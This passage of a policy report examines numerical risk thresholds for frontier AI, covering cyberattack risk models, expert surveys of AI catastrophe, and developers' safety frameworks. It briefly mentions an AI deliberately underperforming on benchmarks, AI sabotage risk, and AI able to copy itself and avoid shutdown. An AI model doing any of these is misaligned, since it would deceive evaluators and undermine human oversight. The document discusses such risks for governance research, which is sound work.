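A benchmark score can also be too low because testers did not bring out an AI's full abilities, or because the AI deliberately performed badly. Murray and colleagues point out that every risk model based on the score would then underestimate the risk, and that the probability of this happening would outweigh any other factor. Adding more scenarios would not correct the error, since they would all use the same scores.

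### Checking the models against incidents

Cyberattacks happen often enough that, in principle, researchers could compare a model's predictions with what actually happens. SaferAI has not yet done so. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers at least make such a comparison possible, because if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none occurs, its builders will know that something is wrong.

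Reliable damage figures are hard to find. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* surveys 27 estimates and notes that security companies may have inflated many of the best-known figures for commercial reasons, while others rest on questionable methods. Victims often keep attacks secret, and attackers rarely publish their failures, so there is little data on how often attempts succeed. Incident records seldom show whether the attacker used AI. As AI becomes a normal part of hacking, researchers will lose the chance to measure what attackers could do without it.

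The best immediate test may be to check parts of a model. Murray and colleagues propose publishing their models' predictions before the start of uplift studies, in which researchers compare the performance of people given access to an AI system with that of people without it. One of their ransomware models also predicts a large increase in attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see such an increase in their own data.

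Success in these tests would be good evidence about common attacks but much weaker evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened, for the same reason that experts' accuracy on ordinary questions does not show how well they judge a one in 10,000 risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that validating a risk model requires comparing it with outcomes, but the model's purpose is to prevent those outcomes. They suggest checking instead whether the result stays stable when analysts vary the inputs. This can reveal a fragile model, though a stable one may still be wrong.

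### Omitted scenarios and lower bounds

SaferAI's nine scenarios cover only some of the ways criminals and states could use AI for cyberattacks. Participants in the 2026 workshop concluded that models with partial coverage may in effect give a lower bound on the total risk. A developer needs an upper bound to show that the risk is no higher than the limit.

Suppose the scenarios in a model add up to an annual risk of catastrophe of 0.3 in 10,000, and the limit is one in 10,000. If the scenarios cover half of the true risk, the true risk is 0.6 in 10,000 and the system complies, but if they cover only a quarter, it is 1.2 in 10,000 and the system exceeds the limit. The developer therefore has to show that its scenarios cover at least 30% of the true risk. Jackson and colleagues report that there are no objective criteria for deciding whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity,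 which has well-developed lists of attack methods.

A lower bound can still show that a system is over the limit. If a few well-supported scenarios already add up to 3 in 10,000, adding more can only raise the total. These models are therefore better suited to showing that a system is too dangerous than that it is safe enough. A regulator would still have to check that the estimates were not too high, since SaferAI's assumptions about access and fixed defences tend to overstate the risk within each scenario.

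Murray and colleagues chose mostly familiar attacks, arguing that new kinds will probably account for a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. This is plausible for total damage, most of which comes from frequent crimes such as fraud and ransomware, but less convincing for catastrophes. A disaster worse than any previous cyberattack could well come from a method criminals have not used before, and the history of nuclear accidents shows how easily experts can neglect an important path to an accident.

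Analysts can allow for causes that a model does not list by adding a standard "leak" term, which is the probability that the event happens even if none of the listed causes occurs. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero to keep their first models simple. Including it would make the total more complete, but a system could meet the one-in-10,000 limit only if the term were well below that figure. Experts would be estimating the probability of attacks that nobody had described, which is about as hard as estimating the total risk directly.

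Murray and colleagues suggest a way to apply a general risk threshold to a small set of models. Analysts would work out how each scenario relates to the wider category it represents, calculate the scenario's share of the permitted risk, and then check whether the developer's safeguards keep the scenario within that share. This gives developers a concrete target for each scenario, but the targets depend on analysts' judgment of how much of the total risk each scenario represents.

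Using several models would help with some of these problems. Jackson and colleagues recommend building models with different structures and comparing the results, as climate scientists do. Differences between the results can show which assumptions matter most. Similar results support a compliance claim only if the models do not all leave out the same scenarios.

### The Berkeley proposal

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity have proposed a Bayesian network specifically for thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each variable depends on the values of those that feed into it. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to calculate the damage from particular attacks. According to a workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues from both teams, the Berkeley network represents the wider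 system of attackers, AI abilities and defences. It estimates the probability that a threat has crossed a threshold, which could then lead to an audit or a pause in deployment.

The network produces a probability that regulators can compare with a limit. It includes defences, so a developer could see how much a new safeguard changed that probability. It can also represent different kinds of uncertainty separately, which would help a regulator see whether a high figure came from strong evidence of danger or from a lack of evidence.

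A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to one another. It can also need a very large number of estimates. A variable that depends on three yes-or-no factors needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and a variable that depends on ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply many of these probabilities with little historical data to guide them. The Berkeley proposal deals better with defences and the form of the result than SaferAI's approach does, but it still depends on elicited probabilities and could still leave out an important path.

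Touzet and colleagues suggest how regulators might use either kind of model. Developers would have to build risk models, independent experts would audit them, and the regulator would compare the results with preset limits before allowing deployment. The workshop participants added that no organisation should audit a model it helped to build. They also thought that a system based on fixed thresholds would probably need simpler, more repeatable models than those researchers use to explore risks. Developers would find it harder to hide a convenient assumption in a simpler model, but the model would also leave out more of what experts know about how attacks happen.

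## Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe set against the thresholds

A risk model leaves out any path to catastrophe that its builders did not think of. Surveys avoid this by asking people directly how likely an AI catastrophe is, whatever the cause. Most published answers are equivalent to more than one in 10,000 per year, but some are lower. The answers concern different events over different periods, and they cover AI worldwide rather than a single system.

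### What the surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts who regularly make forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 members, who come from industry, academia and elsewhere. In May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people) within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a 1% chance if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. By 2100, the figures are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

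*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. If governments and companies took no new measures, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With "pragmatic" new measures, the average was still above 5% for all 24 risks.

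The Delphi study counted a harm as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions, but left out financial losses and intangible damage. An expert who expected a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion but killed no one would have raised the Delphi figure as much as one who expected a pandemic.

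The institute's panel gave a lower probability than the Delphi panel, even for less severe harm. Its median expert estimated a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 and, if it did, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031 from all AI causes together. The Delphi panel gave at least five separate risks a higher probability than that, although its minimum death toll was 20,000 times higher. Only the Delphi study counted intangible harms, which may explain part of the difference. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, especially about the risks they specialise in.

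Saeri and colleagues did not ask the Delphi panel for the combined probability of the 24 risks. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years with no new measures would be at least 93%. If they overlapped completely, it would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated. Their 95% interval for the top risk, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how much the panel's average might vary with a different sample of experts, not how wrong the experts might be.

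Many of the best-known estimates have no end date, so nobody can convert them to yearly figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

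### Why specialists and generalists disagree

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. Their forecasts of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 were proportionally further apart, at 0.01% and 0.35%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

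Some of the disagreement seems to come from general outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon check their accuracy.

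*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the danger may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people see AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

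In a 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts about existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but the median sceptic's estimate of the probability by 2100 had only risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk, not to the discussions.

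Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at most economically valuable mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon it would go far beyond that, whether it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates were much closer for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40% and 30% respectively.

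Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, whereas the concerned group reasoned from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Safety tests on a particular model are unlikely to settle such a disagreement, so a regulator would probably have to make decisions while it continued.

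### Converting the forecasts to yearly risks

If the probability of a catastrophe within T years is p, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>1/T</sup>

Over five years, 0.08% is equivalent to about 1.6 in 10,000 per year, 1% to about 2 in 1,000, and 10% to about 2 in 100. But the institute's panel answered in mid-2026, so "by 2030" covers about four and a half years if it means the end of that year. The table uses each group's own period. It also includes an estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Metaculus users gave an average 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

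| Group | Event | Years | Total probability | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's panel, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 4.5 | 0.08% | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| Institute's panel, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 4.5 | 1% | 22 in 10,000 |
| Delphi panel, top risk, no new measures | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar | 5 | 21.5% | 470 in 10,000 |
| Delphi panel, each risk, with new measures | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar | 5 | over 5% | over 100 in 10,000 |
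| 2022 superforecasters | Over 10% of people die | 8.2 | 0.01% | 0.12 in 10,000 |
| 2022 AI specialists | Over 10% of people die | 8.2 | 0.35% | 4.3 in 10,000 |
| Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction | 75 | 3% | 4.1 in 10,000 |
| 2023 sceptics | Extinction or lasting collapse | 78 | 0.12% | 0.15 in 10,000 |
| 2023 concerned group | Extinction or lasting collapse | 78 | 20% | 29 in 10,000 |

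The 2022 tournament and the 2023 study each produced estimates both above and below one in 10,000 for the same event. All of these estimates might have been lower on a different response scale. When the institute asked the public for odds, with examples of rare events, instead of percentages, the median estimate of extinction risk fell nearly a million-fold.

The assumption of a constant yearly risk is often wrong. In the slow scenario, the institute's panel gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050, which implies about 4.6 in 10,000 per year from 2031 onwards, more than twice the rate before then. Averages up to 2100 are an even poorer guide to next year's risk. A sceptic who does not expect AI to displace humans until 2450 probably thinks the current risk is far below the average for the century.

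The institute's figures also depend on the scenario. If rapid progress had a one in four chance and progress was otherwise slow, the overall probability by 2030 would be 0.31%, or about 7 in 10,000 per year. The right weights are hard to find. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) complained that even the slowest scenario was extremely aggressive, and that the institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, then reported the answers as probabilities. AI progress since then has weakened the first complaint, but the second is sound, because every panellist could expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" without any of them giving rapid progress a one in four chance.

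### The whole world and a single system

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the Delphi study, states that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Saeri and colleagues cite American dam-safety guidelines in support. Those guidelines apply to individual dams, whose owners can strengthen them or lower the water level, whereas the Delphi figures cover the actions of everyone who might build or use AI, including armed forces, criminals and companies that do not exist yet. One of the five most severe risks, a race between developers or states to release AI quickly, does not come from any single system.

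A figure for the whole world sets a minimum for the risk from the most dangerous system. If every AI catastrophe would come from at least one of n systems, their individual risks add up to at least the world's risk, so at least one system accounts for 1/n of it or more. The institute's figure for rapid progress is 22 in 10,000 per year. If that is right, and fewer than 22 systems could cause such a catastrophe, at least one of them exceeds a limit of one in 10,000. The survey doesn't identify which one, and it may not have been built yet.

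A developer could also treat a forecast for all AI systems as an upper bound for its own, because no system can be more likely to cause a catastrophe than all systems together. If the superforecasters of 2022 were right about the whole world, every system's risk of causing a disaster of that size was well below one in 10,000. The argument is valid, but it depends on the superforecasters being right, and the specialists in the same tournament gave a figure 35 times higher. The superforecasters also knew nothing about today's models, and their forecast does not cover an attack that kills 1,000 people.

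A regulator might instead set a limit for the whole world and divide it among developers. If the limit were one in 10,000 per year and there were 20 systems, equal shares would be one in 200,000 each. The regulator would have to reserve some of the total for new systems and for those outside its control. Equal shares per developer would reward a company for splitting in two, while shares based on the number of users would allow the largest companies to create the most risk. Developers could trade their shares, as factories trade pollution permits, but only if someone could measure how much risk each system posed.

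Dividing the risk among developers is even harder when their models pose overlapping dangers. Suppose either of two models could guide a terrorist group through making a weapon. With both available, the annual risk is 2 in 10,000, and withdrawing one leaves it unchanged because the group would use the other. Each developer can truthfully claim that its model adds no risk, although the total is twice the limit. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, assigns each model the average risk it adds across every possible order of release. Whichever model is released first adds 2 in 10,000 and the other adds nothing, so each is assigned 1 in 10,000.

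### Why low and high estimates count differently

Suppose a survey did ask about the annual risk from one system, and most experts put it far below the limit but a minority put it far above. The regulator then has to judge how likely the minority is to be right, and can weigh the two estimates with Ord and colleagues' formula for argument doubt. If w is that probability, h the minority's estimate, m the majority's and L the limit, the system meets the limit only if

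w ≤ (L − m) / (h − m)

If the majority puts the probability of catastrophe at one in 100,000, the minority puts it at one in 100 and the limit is one in 10,000, the regulator has to be at least 99.1% sure that the minority is wrong before it can treat the system as compliant. The median doesn't show this, because it would be one in 100,000 whether the minority said one in 100 or one in 1,000.

The 2023 study provides a real example, though its estimates are for the whole world. The sceptics' estimate works out to 0.15 in 10,000 per year and the concerned group's to 29 in 10,000, so a regulator would need to be about 97% sure that the sceptics were right to treat the threshold as met. Neither the study nor the tournament gives grounds for such confidence, since superforecasters and experts in the tournament were about equally accurate on short-term questions.

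Even the sceptics did not treat their low estimates as evidence that the risk was acceptable. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

A low probability can also reflect very different amounts of evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong it is that one will not. Whatever remains is ignorance. Consider two experts who both give a probability of one in 10,000:

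- One has 0.01% certainty that the catastrophe will happen, 99.99% certainty that it will not, and no ignorance.
- The other has 0.001% certainty that it will happen, 9.999% certainty that it will not, and 90% ignorance.

Lohn's formula divides the certainty for catastrophe by the sum of the certainties for and against it, which gives both experts a probability of one in 10,000. But the plausibility of catastrophe, which is 100% minus the certainty against it, is 0.01% for one expert and 90% for the other. Only the first, who has no ignorance, has good grounds for saying the risk is low.

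These measures also depend on judgement, and Lohn notes that analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. The result can vary widely with the rule used to combine experts' views. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts assign 15% and 20% of their belief to catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. The combined plausibility of catastrophe is 4% under one rule and 32% under another. The approach therefore could not demonstrate compliance with a strict limit, but a developer that relies on a low survey figure should still have to explain what evidence there is against a catastrophe.

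A high estimate can leave compliance unproven, but it does not show that a system exceeds the threshold, since nobody has tested the high estimates any more than the low ones. If the burden of proof is on the developer, unproven compliance is enough to justify more testing, tighter access or a delay.

### Whether any pessimist could block a release

One objection to a rule that lets any one expert block a release is that somebody will always give a high figure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites an estimate of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and one of effectively zero from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Even without such extremes, large panels produce high estimates by chance. Suppose the threshold is an annual risk of one in 10,000, a system's true risk is one in 100,000, and experts' estimates are lognormally distributed with the true risk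 as the median and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Each expert then has a 16% chance of giving an estimate above the threshold, and a panel of ten has an 82% chance of including at least one who does. The rule would therefore stop most systems that were ten times safer than required, and the public would lose whatever benefits they offered.

Under the formula above, not every pessimist can block a system, because each estimate is weighted by how likely it is to be right. A regulator could ask dissenters how this particular system would cause the harm and what evidence would change their minds. The concerned group in the 2023 study, for example, said they would worry less if, by 2030, evaluators had not found AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. A regulator could reasonably give very little weight to an estimate that no evidence could lower, because it leaves the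 developer no way to comply.

Ignoring dissent also gives the most optimistic developer the decisive say. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes situations in which any one of several people can act alone, so the person who most overestimates the benefits is most likely to go ahead. If ten developers estimated the same risk with the errors assumed above, the lowest estimate would typically be about 35 times too low. The paper compares this problem to an auction, where sensible bidders lower their bids because the winner is often the person who has most overvalued the prize. A developer with an unusually low estimate should therefore raise it, and a lone pessimist should likewise lower theirs.

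The paper also discusses Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree. The concerned and sceptical groups started from different assumptions, so a regulator cannot expect discussion to persuade the minority to abandon its estimate.

These replies are weaker when the limit is very strict. If the limit is one in 10,000, and one expert puts the annual risk at one in 1,000 while everyone else puts it at one in 100,000, the dissenter prevents a finding of compliance only if the regulator gives them at least about a 9% chance of being right. If the limit is one in 10 million, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a one in 10,000 chance that the same dissenter is right would be enough, even if everyone else put the risk at zero. No regulator could be that sure that an informed expert was wrong, so at limits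 this strict one credible pessimist could stop a developer from using a survey to show compliance.

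## What developers and governments accept as evidence

California and the European Union both have laws on the most capable AI models, but neither sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Developers therefore do not yet have to persuade anyone that a system's risk is below one in 10,000 per year. Both governments ask developers to assess catastrophic risks, but they accept assessments in words. Developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide what to release.

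### The laws in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition gives a severity for a risk threshold but no probability, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a risk of one in 10,000 per year is material. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, but they choose its thresholds themselves.

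The law also gives developers a reason to keep those thresholds vague. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promised to keep the annual risk below one in 10,000, rather than merely "acceptable", would give the state something definite to enforce.

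In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code goes further than SB 53 by requiring signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. But they may do so in words, and the code's examples include a risk score of "moderate" and a probability of "unlikely". For the four risks that the code singles out, signatories must also define risk tiers based on what a model can do, but they don't have to include risk estimates in these tiers.

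OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both sets of rules, and it is an example of what they allow. OpenAI states that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. However, its criteria for accepting a risk use three tiers of capability for each of these dangers, not a maximum probability. For example, a model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

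OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a risk threshold would, but the developer has to show that the model lacks a capability rather than that the probability of harm is low enough.

### What developers publish

In December 2025, SaferAI researchers scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation.

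These scores partly reflect the reviewers' own views. The reviewers took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which requires a stated probability and severity, and three people worked on both the framework and the review. A company with good reasons for not stating a number would still have scored badly. The scores also measure written commitments, not what companies do, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published new policies since the review.

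xAI might look like an exception, because its August 2025 risk management framework contained numerical limits. It required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can check limits like these, which is a real advantage, but they apply to scores on a test. If malicious users sent 100 such requests a year, a 5% answer rate would mean five answers, and if they sent 100,000, it would mean 5,000. Someone would still have to estimate how many requests there would be and how likely an answer was to lead to an attack.

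Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and began publishing regular Risk Reports on all its models together. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) describes these as reports that "quantify risk". The summary of the first one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rates the risks in words:

- "Very low" for AI that automates research and development.
- "Very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI models, and for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons.
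- "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for help with new types of chemical and biological weapons.

Readers can rank these terms, but they cannot tell whether "very low" means one in 1,000 or one in a million, and a limit of one in 10,000 lies between the two. Anthropic does use a number in describing the sabotage threat. It prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. This is a relative increase, so comparing it with a limit requires knowing the starting risk. A 50% increase adds 0.005 in 10,000 to a risk of one in a million, but 50 in 10,000 to a risk of one in 100.

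The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. If a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, for instance, the developer should argue that the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests would settle such questions. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment is, and suggests that the best solution would be for third parties to judge the arguments.

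Even a strong argument would not function as a risk threshold in Anthropic's decisions. The company describes these standards as recommendations for the whole industry and does not commit to following them unilaterally, because a developer that paused might be overtaken by less careful ones. Its Risk Reports must also explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. Anthropic could in principle accept any level of risk if it expected large enough benefits, which a risk threshold would not allow. In February, it concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test".

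OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, since each new level of capability brings previously unseen behaviour. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company expects each safety claim to be specific enough to test, and each safety case to state its assumptions, its uncertainties and the remaining risk. These expectations do not require the remaining risk to be a number. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release.

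Capability thresholds still triggered the most important recent decision. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so it needed stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, safeguards at this level must "sufficiently minimize" the risks. An internal group of senior staff advises on whether they do, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice. OpenAI also wants Congress to pass "capability-based" national safety rules.

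### A survey of 166 experts

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025) invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Of those invited, 166 took part.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
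| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a challenge | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
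| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Support for numerical thresholds was weak. Nearly a third of respondents (32.2%) neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement about them, the highest share for any of the 98 statements. The statement also covered numerical ranges, so some who agreed may have wanted broad bands rather than a single limit. Schuett and colleagues think the result on strict rules was neutral mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable.

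The experts worried more about who would make the estimates than about whether the result would be a number. They strongly agreed that companies might play down risks, and they preferred accredited outsiders (1.28) to the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system exceeded a threshold. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a suitable tool, which may have made respondents seem more favourable to them. It is also two years old, and some respondents might now answer differently.

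### Whether a limit should decide or inform

Jonas Schuett, who led the survey, had earlier written the best-known defence of the middle position with Koessler and others. They argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions, either directly or by helping to set capability thresholds, but should not determine them. They describe how companies in other industries use risk thresholds directly, by estimating the risk and adding safety measures until the estimate is within the limit. They think that AI developers should start experimenting with this approach, but that an estimate should be only one of several considerations until estimates become more reliable.

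Campos and colleagues want a stronger commitment now, under which a developer would pause if it could not achieve the safeguards needed to stay within its stated risk threshold. Their supporters at SaferAI argue for stating the limit openly because a company's choice of safeguards otherwise implies an acceptable level of risk that outsiders cannot easily examine. They add that a stated limit makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards.

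The two positions differ most when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a panel puts its annual risk at one in 100,000. Under a strict risk threshold of one in 10,000, the developer could release the model without further safeguards. Koessler and colleagues would give more weight to the capability threshold, which protects the public if the panel was too optimistic. Suppose instead that the model has crossed no capability threshold, but the panel puts its annual risk at one in 1,000. The strict threshold would stop the release, but a developer that treated the estimate as one consideration among many could release the model anyway. It would be hard to show that this developer had broken a rule, because almost any decision is consistent with a rule that an estimate should "inform" it.

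*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticizes five companies' frameworks, all from early 2025 or before. It appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI, but does not necessarily reflect the institute's views. Collman and colleagues argue that developers list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and treat everything else as safe. Anthropic's framework at the time, for instance, acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive AI but made no commitments about it because nobody understood it well enough. They argue that developers who understand a danger poorly should raise their estimate of the risk rather than leave it out.

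Collman and colleagues want companies to publish more numerical estimates of risk. The estimates would cover both known and unknown causes, before and after safeguards, and a guess would be acceptable if there was nothing better. They expect the numbers to look poorly justified once other people can examine them, and they consider that a good reason to publish them. The history of the space shuttle supports this view. Because NASA managers had given a number for the chance of disaster, instead of just calling it "very low", Feynman could compare it with the record of earlier rockets.

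Campos and colleagues and Collman and colleagues both want developers to state probabilities, but they disagree mainly about what those estimates could achieve today. Campos and colleagues hope the estimates can guide the choice of safeguards and eventually show that the safeguards are good enough. Collman and colleagues mainly expect them to expose how little developers know. An estimate can be useful for this kind of criticism even if it is far too unreliable to support a release.

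### Why a limit encourages low estimates

A developer that needs an estimate below a limit to release its product has a financial reason to get one. Collman and colleagues argue that developers already face this kind of pressure, because an honest estimate of the total risk could put off investors and lead governments to intervene. A developer could produce a low figure just by making a few defensible choices about how to obtain it, without lying or putting pressure on anyone.

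Suppose a system's true annual risk is one in 1,000, ten times the limit, and experts' estimates are again spread around the true risk with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Each expert then has a 16% chance of giving an estimate below the limit. If the developer speaks informally to 20 experts before choosing a panel, there is a 64% chance that at least three of them think the system complies. The developer could then choose a panel of three experts who all sincerely believe that it does.

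The choice of question can have a similar effect. If ten types of attack each have an annual risk of 0.5 in 10,000, each is within the limit when experts consider it separately, but together they carry a risk of about 5 in 10,000. The method of combining the answers can also change whether the estimate is within the limit. The effects of these choices multiply, so if a developer made three that each lowered the estimate by a factor of three, the result would be 27 times lower.

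A developer could also repeat the exercise and publish only the best result. Suppose that half of all systems meet the limit, and that an impartial panel passes 80% of compliant systems and 30% of non-compliant ones. A system passed by one such panel has a 73% chance of complying. If the developer can commission three independent panels and publish the most favourable result, 99% of compliant systems will pass, but so will 66% of the others. A system with a published pass then has only a 60% chance of complying.

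Failures, however, become more informative. A system that fails with a single impartial panel still has a 22% chance of complying, but one that fails with all three has only a 2% chance. An estimate above the limit is therefore strong evidence of danger when the developer had every opportunity to get a lower one. A regulator could use estimates without trusting the developer by treating a high estimate as a reason to stop a release but not treating a low one as sufficient for approval. This would keep the firmness that Campos and colleagues want while addressing Koessler and colleagues' concern about unreliable estimates. Developers would then have a reason not to ask for an estimate, so the regulator would have to make estimates compulsory.

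Capability thresholds create a similar temptation, because a developer can test a model half-heartedly. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the models. An outsider with access to the model can repeat a test properly and see whether the score rises, but nobody can check an expert's estimate of one in 100,000 in the same way.

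### Remedies, and which ones developers have tried

The most direct remedy is for an independent organisation, rather than the developer, to choose the experts, write the questions and combine the answers, preferably with funding that does not depend on the result. SaferAI and the Forecasting Research Institute have run such panels, but theirs dealt with general scenarios or with AI worldwide, not with whether a particular company's system met a limit. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own specialists assess the risk and draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate.

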